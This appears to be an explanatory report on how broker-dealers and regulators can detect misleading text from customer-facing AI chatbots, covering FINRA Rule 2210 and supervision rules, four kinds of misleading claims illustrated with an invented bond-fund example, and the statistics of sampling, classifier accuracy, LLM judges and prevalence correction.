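# Detecting misleading AI-generated text under supervisory review

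## What misleading text is and who has to check it

Misleading text is text likely to leave its reader with a false belief that matters to a decision, whether or not any sentence in it is false. Financial regulators have long forbidden it in advertisements, letters and emails. Firms now also write to customers with large language models (LLMs), programs that generate text in reply to a prompt, and one chatbot on a busy website can produce more messages than a compliance department could read. In May 2024 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation that supervises brokers in the United States, told firms that they are responsible for their communications whether a human or an AI system produced them.

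Someone has to find the misleading messages among the acceptable ones. A firm or a regulator can read a sample, log and monitor the system as it runs, or have a program label every message. How well each method works depends on how the text misleads.

### Four ways to mislead

People infer more from a text than it literally states. A customer who asks how a fund has done, and hears only about three good years, will assume that those years are typical, because an honest adviser who knew of seven worse ones would have mentioned them. The answer doesn't state this, but its selection of facts leads the customer to believe it. A sentence-by-sentence check for falsehoods will therefore pass some misleading texts. The definition also doesn't require intent, so a chatbot's answer can be misleading even if the chatbot had no wish to deceive.

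In an invented case, a chatbot on a broker's website gives four bad answers to customers' questions about a bond fund, which pools investors' money to buy government and company debt. The fund charges 0.63% a year. In its best three of the past ten years it returned 8%, 7% and 6%, and in its worst it lost 12%. Its price falls when interest rates rise, and nobody guarantees the return.

It tells one customer that the return is guaranteed. This claim is outright false, and anyone who knows what a bond fund is can reject it without looking anything up.

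It tells another customer that the fee is 0.36% instead of 0.63%. A subtly false claim like this is a plausible statement that is wrong in one detail, such as a figure, date or condition. The sentence shows no sign of the error, so a reviewer has to check the fund's documents to find it. On $10,000, the customer pays $27 a year more than expected. The difference is small, but it makes the fund look cheaper than a rival that charges 0.45%.

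When asked about the fund's past performance, the chatbot quotes only the 8%, the 7% and the 6%. These figures match the fund's records, but the answer is an unbalanced claim, a true statement that misleads because it leaves out or plays down a material risk, cost or comparison. A reviewer cannot point to an incorrect word because the fault is an omission.

A context-dependent claim is sound for some readers or questions and misleading for others. Suppose two customers ask a chatbot where to put some savings, and it gives both the same reply, recommending an investment fund. A customer who will leave the money alone for twenty years can wait out a fall in the fund's price. One who needs it in three months for a deposit on a house may have to sell just after the price has dropped. A reviewer who sees only the reply cannot tell which customer received it, and the full conversation helps only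 if the customer mentioned the deadline.

These kinds partly overlap. A recommendation that omits the risk of loss is unbalanced for every reader, but it does the most harm to the person with three months. In practice, the kinds differ in the information a checker needs. General knowledge is enough to reject the guaranteed return. Checking the fee requires the current version of the right document. A checker can fault the best-years answer only by knowing the fund's whole record and having a view on which parts of it matter to an investor. Checking the savings answer requires facts about the reader that the firm may not have.

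### The legal standards

FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public*, usually called Rule 2210, governs what brokers may write to investors. Communications must be "fair and balanced" and give the reader a sound basis for evaluating the facts. Brokers may not make any "false, exaggerated, unwarranted, promissory or misleading" claim, or omit a material fact or qualification if the omission, in context, would make the text misleading.

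All four of the chatbot's answers break this rule, under different provisions. The guaranteed return is false and promissory. The 0.36% fee is a false statement, which FINRA bans regardless of intent. The best-years answer omits material facts, lacks the balanced treatment of risks and benefits that FINRA requires, and comes close to implying that past performance will recur, which the rule forbids separately. If the fund is an ordinary mutual fund, the broker must also give standardised performance figures and the fund's expense ratio alongside any returns it quotes. FINRA has described a similar practice, "cherry picking", as misleading when promoters of private investment programmes show the returns on successful holdings and leave out the poor ones.

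The savings answer falls under a provision that requires brokers to consider who will receive a communication and to give explanations appropriate to that audience. This is easier to do in a brochure for retired teachers than in a chat window open to anybody. FINRA adds that a federal rule, Regulation Best Interest, also applies when an AI system recommends a security to a retail customer.

FINRA lets firms link to further explanation only if the message containing the link is itself fair and balanced, so adding a link does not make a misleading answer compliant. A broker that attached the fund's prospectus to every chatbot reply would still be in breach on four counts.

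Rule 2210 also bans most predictions of investment performance. *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* (Almazora, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that must approve FINRA's rule changes, accepted a new exception for projected and targeted returns. A firm that relies on it needs policies to ensure that the projection is relevant to its audience's likely finances and objectives. The firm must also explain the assumptions and risks and keep a record of the source. The exception generally does not cover messages for the general retail public, so it offers little to a broker with a public chatbot. The content standards have not changed, and the exception does not allow a chatbot to promise a guaranteed return.

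In the United Kingdom, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires a firm's communications to be "fair, clear and not misleading". Neither regulator limits this duty to avoiding false sentences.

### Who must check, and when

FINRA sorts written messages into three categories by audience. Correspondence goes to 25 or fewer retail investors within any 30-day period, and a retail communication goes to more than 25. An institutional communication goes only to institutional investors, such as government bodies, large retirement plans and other brokers. A retail investor is anyone else, with or without an account at the firm.

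A chatbot's output can fall into any of these classes, depending, according to FINRA's chatbot guidance, on the nature and number of the people who receive it. A reply written for one customer looks like correspondence. A stock answer about the fund's fee that goes out word for word to 26 people in a month is a retail communication. A chatbot that only pension managers can use produces institutional communications. The most common case is harder to classify. A language model writes each answer afresh, so 500 customers who ask the same question receive 500 slightly different paragraphs with the same content. FINRA's chatbot guidance contains no test for deciding whether these are 500 pieces of correspondence or one retail communication.

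The classification matters because a registered principal, meaning a supervisor with the relevant FINRA qualification, must approve each retail communication before the firm uses it. FINRA exempts some retail communications from this requirement, chiefly posts in interactive online forums and messages that neither make a recommendation nor promote the firm's products or services. The second exemption would normally cover a chatbot message that explains the facts about a retirement account, but not one that recommends the bond fund.

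A principal cannot approve a model's replies to a customer in advance, as they could a script or template, because the model composes them during the conversation. In *Communications with the Public*, a request for comment issued in July 2026, FINRA acknowledged that the speed and volume of AI-generated text make the prior-approval requirement harder to apply, and it proposed letting firms decide, based on risk, which retail communications need approval in advance.

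*3110. Supervision*, a FINRA rule, covers correspondence and lets a firm review messages after they are sent. The firm needs written procedures suited to its business, size, structure and customers. It must always review certain messages, including complaints, customers' instructions, and anything involving customers' funds and securities. It decides how much of the rest to review based on risk. A registered principal must conduct the reviews, and merely opening a message does not count as reviewing it. The principal may delegate parts of the work but remains responsible for it. The record must identify the reviewer, the message, the date and any action taken on a significant problem.

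A firm that does not read all its correspondence before sending it must train its staff in the procedures, document the training, and carry out surveillance and follow-up. Training is a sensible safeguard when employees write the letters, but it does very little for a chatbot, so the firm has to rely almost entirely on surveillance. The requirements for institutional communications are similar. The firm writes its own procedures for how a principal reviews them, and uses training and surveillance to cover whatever it does not read in advance.

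Firms have had this latitude since the rules changed in 1998. Brokers previously had to review all their representatives' correspondence about soliciting or executing trades, but the volume of email made that impractical, according to FINRA's *Supervision of Electronic Communications* (2007). Under the same guidance, a firm can screen messages against a keyword list, called a lexicon, or read a random percentage of them. FINRA set no minimum percentage, but the amount has to be reasonable for the firm's size, business and customers. An employee with a disciplinary history may warrant a larger share.

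FINRA described several weaknesses of keyword lists. If the list contains "guarantee", it will flag every email whose footer says the firm does not guarantee something, unless the software skips disclaimers. It can also miss words inside images and messages from employees who know which words to avoid. A chatbot has no motive to evade the list, but its misleading answers can still get past it. The guaranteed-return answer contains an obvious trigger word, but the other three answers may contain none. FINRA advised firms to consider combining keyword screening with random review, and to understand the limits of any automated tool.

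Those limits matter more because a message can count as reviewed even if no person has seen it. Under FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 14-10* (2014), when screening software processes a message and does not select it for further attention, the firm may use the software's electronic record as evidence of review. FINRA holds the supervisor responsible for any deficiency in the screening criteria that keeps the system from being "reasonably designed".

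According to FINRA's *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024), known as Notice 24-09, FINRA's existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool, whether a firm builds it or gets it as a feature of a supplier's product. A firm that uses generative AI to review correspondence should have procedures that cover model risk, data privacy and integrity, and the model's reliability and accuracy. FINRA set no minimum accuracy and prescribed no method for measuring it, so each firm has to decide how accurate its model must be.

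The regulator, FINRA, also reviews some communications itself. Brokers must file certain retail communications with its advertising department, including most that promote a particular mutual fund, and new firms must file their widely distributed material before using it. Correspondence and institutional communications are ordinarily exempt from filing, though FINRA can demand any written communication in a spot check. If a broker classes its chatbot's replies as correspondence, FINRA will not ordinarily see them unless it asks.

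### Sampling, monitoring and classifiers

Sampling means reviewing some of the texts and drawing conclusions about the rest. Those conclusions are reliable only if the texts are selected at random, with a known probability for each. Suppose the broker's chatbot sends 100,000 answers a month and staff read 1,000 of them at random. They can estimate how many of the 100,000 are misleading, but they cannot correct the misleading ones among the 99,000 they did not read. Selecting by risk, for instance by reading every answer that recommends a product, should find more misleading answers per hour of work, but the share of misleading answers in that selection is not a reliable estimate of the share among all 100,000.

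Monitoring is the continuous logging and checking of a deployed system's prompts and outputs. The log keeps the customer's question next to the reply, which can be decisive in checking the savings answer. If the customer typed that the money had to be available in three months, only the prompt shows that the recommendation was wrong. If a supplier updates the model in June and the chatbot begins to quote a fee of 0.36%, a weekly tally of the fees it has quoted will show the change. A person, a tally or a classifier still has to identify the bad entries, so monitoring is only as good as these checks. FINRA accepts generative AI tools as part of a firm's supervision of its communications if the firm vets, tests and monitors them.

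A classifier is a program that labels each text, for example as compliant or not. The crudest kind is a keyword list, while others learn from texts that people have already labelled. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to classify or grade text, for example by giving it the wording of Rule 2210 and asking whether a message complies. A grounding check is narrower and tests whether a source document supports a generated statement. With the fund's documents as the source, a sound grounding check would reject the 0.36% fee but pass the best-years answer, because the documents support all three of that answer's figures. A classifier can label all 100,000 answers, but it will get some wrong, and the firm needs to know how many misleading answers it passes and how many compliant ones it flags.

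### Measuring how well a check works

Suppose the broker collects 1,000 of the chatbot's answers, has an expert decide which are misleading, and then runs a classifier on the same answers. The counts below are invented.

| Expert's label | Classifier flags | Classifier does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Acceptable | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

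Prevalence is the share of all texts that are misleading, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Sensitivity, which computer scientists usually call recall, is the share of misleading texts that the check flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The miss rate is the share of misleading texts that it does not flag, here 20%. Specificity is the share of acceptable texts that the check does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%.

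Precision is the share of flagged texts that are misleading. Here it is 40 of 135, about 30%, so whoever reviews the flagged texts finds more than two false alarms for every real case. Precision is this low, even with a specificity of 90%, because acceptable answers outnumber misleading ones by nineteen to one, and it drops further as misleading text gets rarer.

Published tests often compress these figures into one. The commonest is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity:

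F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity)

The F1 for the table is 0.43. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, here precision and recall, so a classifier cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything or by flagging only its most confident case. Some researchers also compute F1 for the acceptable class, which is 0.94 here, and average the two into a "macro" F1 of 0.69.

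The classifier's plain accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, is 89.5%. Plain accuracy is a poor guide when misleading text is rare, because a program that flagged nothing would score 95% on these answers and find none of the 50 misleading ones. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, avoids this problem. The classifier's balanced accuracy is 85%, compared with 50% for the program that flags nothing.

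F1 gives a missed case and a false alarm the same weight. A firm has little reason to weight them equally, since a false alarm takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time and a miss may cost a customer part of a house deposit. Reporting sensitivity and precision separately is more useful. Sensitivity can still hide the most important problem, which is that a classifier misses one kind of misleading claim entirely. Suppose 40 of the 50 misleading answers call the return guaranteed, and the other 10 are unbalanced because they quote only the best years. A classifier that catches all 40 guarantees and none of the unbalanced answers still has a sensitivity of 80%.

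All these measures depend on the expert's label being correct, but the label is a judgment. Checking the swapped digits takes little more than looking up the fee, but competent people differ on whether an answer is "balanced" or its explanation is appropriate to the audience. FINRA's own rulings are also judgments. When a broker files a communication, staff reply with a letter stating whether it is consistent with the standards and, if not, why. Commenters raised the consistency of those reviews with FINRA before its 2026 proposal, and FINRA in turn asked firms whether they find the letters "useful, accurate and material".

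A filing may also be labeled noncompliant without being misleading. FINRA applies the label to any filing that is not fully compliant, whether the violation is substantive or merely technical. For example, an advertisement that fails to display the broker's name prominently breaks Rule 2210 even if it gives nobody a false idea of the fund. The rate of noncompliance is therefore not the prevalence of misleading text, although the two overlap.

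Researchers can gauge how reliable the labels are by having two experts label the same texts independently. The raw rate of agreement overstates reliability because it includes agreement by chance. Two people who each flagged 5% of the texts at random would agree on about 90% of them, nearly always because neither had flagged the text. Researchers often report Cohen's kappa instead, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete.

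The experts can agree and still be wrong. If both miss the 0.36% fee, the answer enters the test set as acceptable, and a classifier that catches the error is penalized for a false alarm.

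## What sampling and screening can show in theory

A firm can use a random sample to estimate what share of its chatbot's replies is misleading. If it wants to find the misleading replies and correct them, it can use a classifier, though the classifier may flag ten times as many replies as are actually misleading. We assume for now that a person who reads a reply always labels it correctly.

### What a random sample proves

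If reviewers read 300 random replies and find nothing misleading, the true rate could still be above zero, because a sample can miss rare faults. When a share p of all replies is misleading, the chance of drawing 300 acceptable ones is (1 − p)^300. That chance is 4.9% at p = 1% and smaller at higher rates, so the reviewers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. When a sample of n texts contains no faults, the rule of three puts this upper limit at roughly 3 ÷ n.

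By the same arithmetic, if a fault occurs once in 1,000 replies, reviewers must read about 3,000 replies to have a 95% chance of encountering it at least once. Reading 1,000 gives them only a 63% chance.

When reviewers find faults, the lower end of the interval is also above zero. Eight misleading replies in 400 suggest a rate of 2%, but the true rate could be from roughly 1% to 4%. If the chatbot sends a million replies a month, that range means about 10,000 to 40,000 misleading replies, of which the reviewers have found eight. Halving the width of the interval requires reading about four times as many replies.

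The textbook formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, gives 0.6% to 3.4% for the same sample, which is too low at both ends. For a sample with no faults, it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the fault rate is known to be exactly zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using such intervals, which rely on the central limit theorem, for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

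These limits depend on how many texts the reviewers read and hardly at all on how many the firm sent, so a fixed percentage is a poor standard for review. A firm that reads 1% of 2,000 messages reads 20, and if all 20 are acceptable, it has shown only that its rate of unacceptable messages is below 14%. If it sent a million messages, reading 1% would mean reading 10,000, and finding them all acceptable would show that the rate is below 0.03%.

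Acceptance sampling suits a firm that needs only a decision, such as whether to keep a new version of the chatbot running. It sets a rule in advance for accepting or rejecting a batch, but does not estimate the error rate (*On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, 2024). A strict rule also rejects some good versions. If the firm accepts a version only when a sample of 300 replies contains no misleading ones, a version that misleads in 0.2% of its replies will fail 45% of the time.

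### Reading more of the risky replies

Reading replies at random is inefficient when misleading replies are much more common in one kind of conversation. In stratified sampling, the firm divides the replies into groups and draws a random sample from each. Suppose a chatbot sends 100,000 replies a month, of which 10,000 recommend a product. Reviewers read 500 of the recommendations and 500 of the other 90,000 replies. They find 40 misleading replies among the recommendations (8%) and 5 among the others (1%).

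The raw rate of 45 in 1,000 is too high because recommendations make up half the sample but only a tenth of the chatbot's output. Weighting each sampled reply by the number of replies it represents corrects this. Reviewers read 500 of the 10,000 recommendations and 500 of the 90,000 other replies, so each sampled recommendation represents 20 replies and each of the others represents 180. The estimate is then 40 × 20 + 5 × 180 = 1,700 misleading replies, or 1.7% of the output.

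A simple random sample of 1,000 would have contained about 17 misleading replies instead of 45, so the stratified sample gives the firm more cases to correct and learn from. It does not make the estimate of the overall rate more precise, because most of the uncertainty comes from the five faults that each represent 180 replies. The interval runs from about 0.9% to 2.5% under either design.

Risk-weighted sampling applies the same idea to individual texts. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest, the image-sharing site, runs every day to estimate how many views go to content that breaks its rules. An item's chance of selection rises with its views and a risk score from another program. The estimate divides each selected item's contribution by its chance of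 selection, so items that were less likely to be selected count for more. The share of violations in these samples was 6 to 11 times higher than when Pinterest selected by views alone.

A firm can tilt its sample too far toward high risk scores. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, sampling in proportion to the risk score narrowed the interval by about 46%. Sampling in proportion to the score's fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as it was with the plain score, because a few unlikely picks with very large weights dominated each estimate.

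Reweighting also fails for any text that has no chance of selection. Pinterest adds a small constant to every score so that even the safest-looking item can enter the sample. If a broker reads only messages flagged by its keyword list, it will never read an answer that quotes a fund's best years but contains no listed word, and reweighting the flagged messages cannot correct for that omission.

### Replies that resemble one another

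The calculations so far treat each reply as independent of the others, but many of a chatbot's replies share a prompt template, the fixed instructions that the firm adds to each customer's question. If a template contains the wrong fee, most of the replies that depend on it will be wrong, and reading 25 of them reveals little more than reading a few.

Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

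design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of texts in each family, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, which is 0 when texts in a family are no more alike than any others and 1 when they are all right or all wrong together. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 25 texts per family and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates. Three hundred replies from 12 templates then have an effective sample size of about 88, and finding no fault in them puts the rate below about 3.3%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent replies would give. If the correlation were 1, the effective sample size would be 12 and the limit would be 22%. The paper cautions that substituting the effective sample size is an approximation.

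Measured correlations can be much higher than 0.1. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), researchers put 120 prompts to four models five times each, and the 2,400 replies were equivalent to about 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance advice, generates about 45 questions from each rule. The correlation within a rule is about 0.9, so the full set is equivalent to only about 130 independent questions, a fortieth of its nominal size. A classifier's measured accuracy needs the same adjustment when its test texts come in related groups, according to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026).

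Adding more templates to a sample therefore helps more than adding more replies from each template. Model versions are a harder problem, because every reply the firm reads in May comes from a single version, the May one. Even ten thousand clean replies in May put no limit on the error rate of a version the supplier installs in June.

### Screening a million replies

If the firm runs a classifier with 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity on a million replies, the results depend heavily on how many of the replies are misleading.

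| | 0.5% misleading | 10% misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading replies | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Misleading and flagged | 4,250 | 85,000 |
| Misleading and missed | 750 | 15,000 |
| Acceptable but flagged | 49,750 | 45,000 |
| All flagged replies | 54,000 | 130,000 |
| Precision | 8% | 65% |

At 0.5% prevalence, reviewers who read the flagged replies find eleven or twelve false alarms for each misleading reply. Reading all the flagged replies takes 2,700 hours at three minutes each. At 10% prevalence, the same classifier looks good because two in three of its flags are correct. A rate that high is possible, since FINRA's reviews have found noncompliance rates of 10% and 24%, although noncompliant text is not always misleading. Precision measured on a test set where a tenth or half of the texts are misleading will not hold for a chatbot that rarely misleads.

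When misleading text is rare, specificity has far more effect on precision than sensitivity does. If the classifier caught all 5,000 misleading replies at the same specificity, precision would rise only to 9%. Raising specificity from 95% to 99% instead would cut the false alarms to 9,950 and raise precision to 30%.

The 750 missed replies make up about one in every 1,260 of the 946,000 unflagged replies, so reviewers would have to read some 3,800 unflagged replies for a 95% chance of finding at least one miss. Measuring sensitivity takes even more work. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) used language models to scan records of AI agents' test runs for faults in the tests. They calculated that a usable estimate of sensitivity needs about 100 confirmed cases. At 0.5% prevalence, reviewers would have to read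 about 20,000 random replies to collect that many. Mohl and colleagues read extra flagged records and weighted the results to correct for this, but still had difficulty reaching 100.

### Correcting the flag rate

The classifier flags 5.4% of the replies when only 0.5% are misleading, so its flag rate needs correcting before anyone treats it as an estimate. The flags consist of correct detections and false alarms:

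flag rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the figures for the million replies, the numerator is 0.054 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.004 and the denominator is 0.85 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.8. Dividing gives 0.005, which matches the true rate of 0.5%. The formula cannot be used when a check flags misleading and acceptable texts at the same rate, because the denominator is then zero, as *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains.

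The firm recovered the true rate exactly only because it knew the classifier's error rates exactly. False alarms account for nearly all of the 5.4%, and subtracting them leaves a remainder so small that a slight error in the assumed specificity outweighs it. If the firm assumes a specificity of 96% when it is really 95%, it will estimate a rate of 1.7%, more than three times the true rate. If it assumes 94%, the estimate is −0.8%, which is impossible. In *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, a letter on COVID-19 surveys, Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) criticise the method for often producing negative estimates and for treating a test's accuracy as certain.

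An error in sensitivity changes the estimate much less. Assuming a sensitivity of 75% instead of 85% would move the estimate only from 0.5% to 0.57%. Errors in specificity also matter less when misleading replies are more common. If 10% of the replies were misleading, a one-point error in specificity would put the estimate at 8.9% or 11.1%, which a firm could tolerate.

Measuring a specificity of 95% to within one percentage point takes human labels on about 1,800 acceptable replies, and measuring it to within a tenth of a point takes about 180,000. Pinterest faces the same problem with the language model that labels its samples. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when 0.1% of views go to violations, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the measured violations false. They therefore tune the model's instructions mainly to reduce false alarms and put most of their checking effort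 into acceptable items.

### Combining machine labels with human ones

Reviewers who label thousands of replies to measure a classifier could estimate the rate of misleading replies by counting them in that sample. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) worked out when a Rogan–Gladen correction makes better use of the same human labels than counting does. Their formula implies that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must exceed about 85% on both, even at a true rate of 50%, where the correction has its greatest advantage. None of the seven LLM judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes between pairs of answers, met the condition for the correction to be better. A small model met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

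Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced, avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. The firm runs the classifier on everything, has people label a random sample, and uses that sample to measure how far the classifier overshoots:

estimate = machine's rate on all replies − (machine's rate − human rate) on the labelled sample

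Suppose the classifier flags 5.4% of the million replies. In a random sample of 1,000, it flags 56 and reviewers find 6 misleading. The classifier overshoots by 50 in 1,000, or 5 percentage points, and subtracting this from 5.4% gives an estimate of 0.4%. Human labels alone would have given 0.6%. The estimate is lower because the sample had a slightly higher share of flagged replies than the full million, so it probably had a slightly higher share of misleading ones too.

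That adjustment is too large if the flags are mostly false alarms. A tuned version, PPI++, weights the machine labels by a factor λ and ignores them when λ = 0. The estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ even if the classifier is biased, according to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), and a suitable λ makes it at least as precise as one from human labels alone.

The table compares the methods for the 85%/95% classifier, using the variance formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026). It gives the number of human labels each method needs to match the precision of 1,000 human labels used alone, assuming the firm runs the classifier on a practically unlimited number of replies. The last row instead uses the ordinary formula for a stratified sample.

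| Method | 0.5% misleading | 10% misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 15,000 | 960 |
| PPI | 9,700 | 660 |
| Tuned PPI (PPI++) | 940 | 490 |
| Using flags to choose what people read | 340 | 340 |

Tuned PPI halves the human work when prevalence is 10%, but saves only 6% when prevalence is 0.5%. At the lower prevalence, the two untuned corrections are far worse than not using the classifier at all. More than nine in ten flags are false at that prevalence, so a flag does little to predict what a reviewer will decide.

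The classifier is more useful for choosing which replies people read. The 340 in the last row comes from drawing about 35% of the replies people read from the flagged group and 65% from the unflagged group, then weighting the results as in any stratified sample. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) develops the general form of this approach and treats PPI as the special case in which people label a uniform random sample.

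The reduction in replies to read is an average, and at 0.5% prevalence it is unreliable. About 220 of the 340 replies would be unflagged, and most samples of that size would contain none of the 750 misses. In those cases the estimate would be slightly low. Occasionally reviewers would find one miss, and that alone would raise the estimate by more than 0.4 percentage points. A firm that wants a dependable figure would still have to read several thousand replies.

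All these methods estimate a rate. After a perfect correction, the firm knows that about 5,000 replies are misleading and that the classifier has missed about 750 of them, but it doesn't know which 750.

### When old measurements go stale

Human labels are expensive, so firms will want to reuse them. Whether reuse is valid depends on what has changed since the labelling. If the chatbot starts to mislead more often but the classifier's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, a Rogan–Gladen correction based on the old labels remains valid. Lee and colleagues show that PPI based on the old labels becomes biased, because the average overshoot depends on how many replies are misleading.

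The assumption of constant error rates often fails when the chatbot changes. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), two LLM judges graded two models' answers to biology questions. Both judges graded one model's answers much less accurately than the other's. The model they graded less accurately was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but a Rogan–Gladen correction that used one set of error rates for both models put it 33 points behind with one judge's grades and 22 points behind with the other's. Both intervals excluded zero.

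A broker that measures its classifier on May's replies and reuses the figures after an update in June may report a rise in misleading replies when only the classifier's error rate has risen, or miss a real rise. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge separately for each model and publishing its sensitivity and specificity with the corrected result. PPI with fresh labels for each model did better in Fiedler's biology test, though most of its intervals also missed the true difference.

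A regulator might want proof that the share of misleading replies is below some limit, and uncertainty about the classifier makes that harder to prove. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the limit into a flag rate, then lowers it to allow for error in the measured sensitivity and specificity. For the 85%/95% classifier, a limit of 1% misleading replies corresponds to a flag rate of 5.8%. If the firm has measured the classifier's error rates on only about 1,000 random replies, the formula lowers the cut-off to about 4.6%. A chatbot with 0.5% misleading replies has a flag rate of 5.4%, so it fails the test even though it is well within the limit. It would pass if the firm knew the classifier's error rates exactly. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes estimating the judge's error rates and the failure rate together instead of correcting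 the flag rate afterwards.

### Two checks on the same reply

Firms rarely rely on one check. Commonly, a classifier flags replies and a reviewer then decides which flags are right. If the classifier catches 85% of the misleading replies and the reviewer recognises 80% of those, together they catch 0.85 × 0.80 = 68%. Of the 5,000 misleading replies in the million, 3,400 are corrected and 1,600 are not. Adding the reviewer lowers the share caught because either check can let a misleading reply through.

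The benefit is higher precision. If the reviewer also clears 95% of the false alarms, about 2,500 of the 49,750 remain, and 58% of the replies the firm finally treats as misleading are actually misleading.

The firm can also run two checks in parallel, applying both to every reply and acting on a flag from either. Suppose the first misses 15% of misleading replies and the second misses 20%. If their errors are independent, both miss only 0.15 × 0.20 = 3%, or 150 of the 5,000. If the second check also misses every misleading reply that the first misses, both miss 15%, or 750, and the second check adds only false alarms. If each check has 95% specificity and their errors are independent, together they would wrongly flag about 97,000 acceptable replies.

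Two language models that see the same text are unlikely to judge it independently. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine models is worth only two independent votes. Checks can also fail together because they lack the same information. Two classifiers that see only the reply will both pass a recommendation that is wrong only for a customer with a short deadline, so the firm does better to pair one of them with a check that reads the whole conversation.

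### Correct labels and a stable system

All of these results assume that the human labels are correct. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes the prevalence effect, a tendency to miss more bad cases when they are rare. Reviewers of a mostly sound chatbot face this situation. If they miss a fifth of the misleading replies, the estimated rate settles at 0.4% instead of the true 0.5%, and a larger sample only narrows the interval around the wrong figure. If they also wrongly flag 0.5% of the acceptable replies, which can easily happen when experts disagree about what counts as balanced, the estimate rises to 0.9%.

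A clean sample is weaker evidence when reviewers miss faults. Mohl and colleagues calculate that a perfect reviewer can rule out a fault rate of 5% by finding no faults in 59 texts, while a reviewer who notices half the faults needs to find none in 119. If reviewers do not consider it misleading to show only a fund's best years, no number of clean samples can show that the chatbot rarely does so.

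The calculations also assume that the chatbot, its customers' questions and the classifier stay the same while the firm collects its sample. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found that changes in the mix of topics and in labelling decisions often changed the daily figures more than sampling error did. A firm can reduce this problem by sampling continuously, but small daily samples are slow to reveal a change. Suppose a chatbot sends a million replies a month, and an update makes it quote the wrong fee in 2% of them. Reviewers who read ten random replies a day will probably see the error within four days, but they need fifteen days to be 95% sure of seeing it. By then, about 10,000 replies will have quoted the wrong fee.

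## Benchmark tests on false and subtly false statements

To use these calculations, a firm needs to know its classifier's sensitivity and specificity. Researchers estimate them with benchmarks, which are collections of texts with known labels. Most benchmarks for factual errors test whether a detector flags hallucinations, which are generated statements that are false or that their source does not support. Real hallucinations take time to collect and label, so researchers often have a language model alter true statements instead, then count how many of the altered statements the detector flags.

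### Five ways to look for a wrong fee

Suppose a broker's chatbot tells a customer that a bond fund charges 0.36% a year, when the prospectus lists the fee as 0.63%.

A keyword list takes almost no compute and needs no source. It passes the answer because the answer contains no forbidden word. Adding "fee" to the list would catch the error but would also flag every answer that quotes the fee correctly.

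A grounding check depends on finding the right document. The program searches the firm's files for the passage most relevant to the answer, and a model trained for the task checks whether that passage supports the answer. The model should reject the 0.36% figure if the search returns the fee table, but if the search returns a page about the fund's holdings, the model has nothing to compare the figure with.

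A long answer may contain one wrong figure among a dozen correct statements, and judging the answer as a whole can miss it. Some systems therefore split the answer into claims that each state one fact, and retrieve evidence for each one. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) presents such a system for questions about company filings. The system sorts claims into six types and checks each type differently. To check a claim about a fund's fee, it would extract the figure, unit, period and fund name, and look for the matching cell in a table.

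If the chatbot had instead told the customer to expect a charge of $36 a year on $10,000, the correct figure, $63, would not appear in any cell in the prospectus, because it has to be calculated from the fee. FinGround checks such claims by finding the formula in a library, taking the inputs from the table and redoing the arithmetic, allowing 0.5% for rounding. On 200 claims that involved a calculation, it caught every error. FActScore, a general-purpose claim-splitting system from 2023, caught 57% of them.

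Another method needs no document but several answers. The firm puts the same question to the chatbot repeatedly, on the theory that a model which is guessing will give different figures each time. Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024, groups the answers by meaning, so that "0.36%" and "36 basis points" count as the same answer. It then measures how widely they spread:

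entropy = −Σ p × ln(p)

Here p is the share of answers in each group. If seven of ten answers give 0.63% and three give 0.36%, the entropy is 0.61. If all ten agree, it is zero. The method can therefore detect a guess, but not a consistent error, such as when a chatbot reads the fee from an outdated prospectus and answers 0.36% every time.

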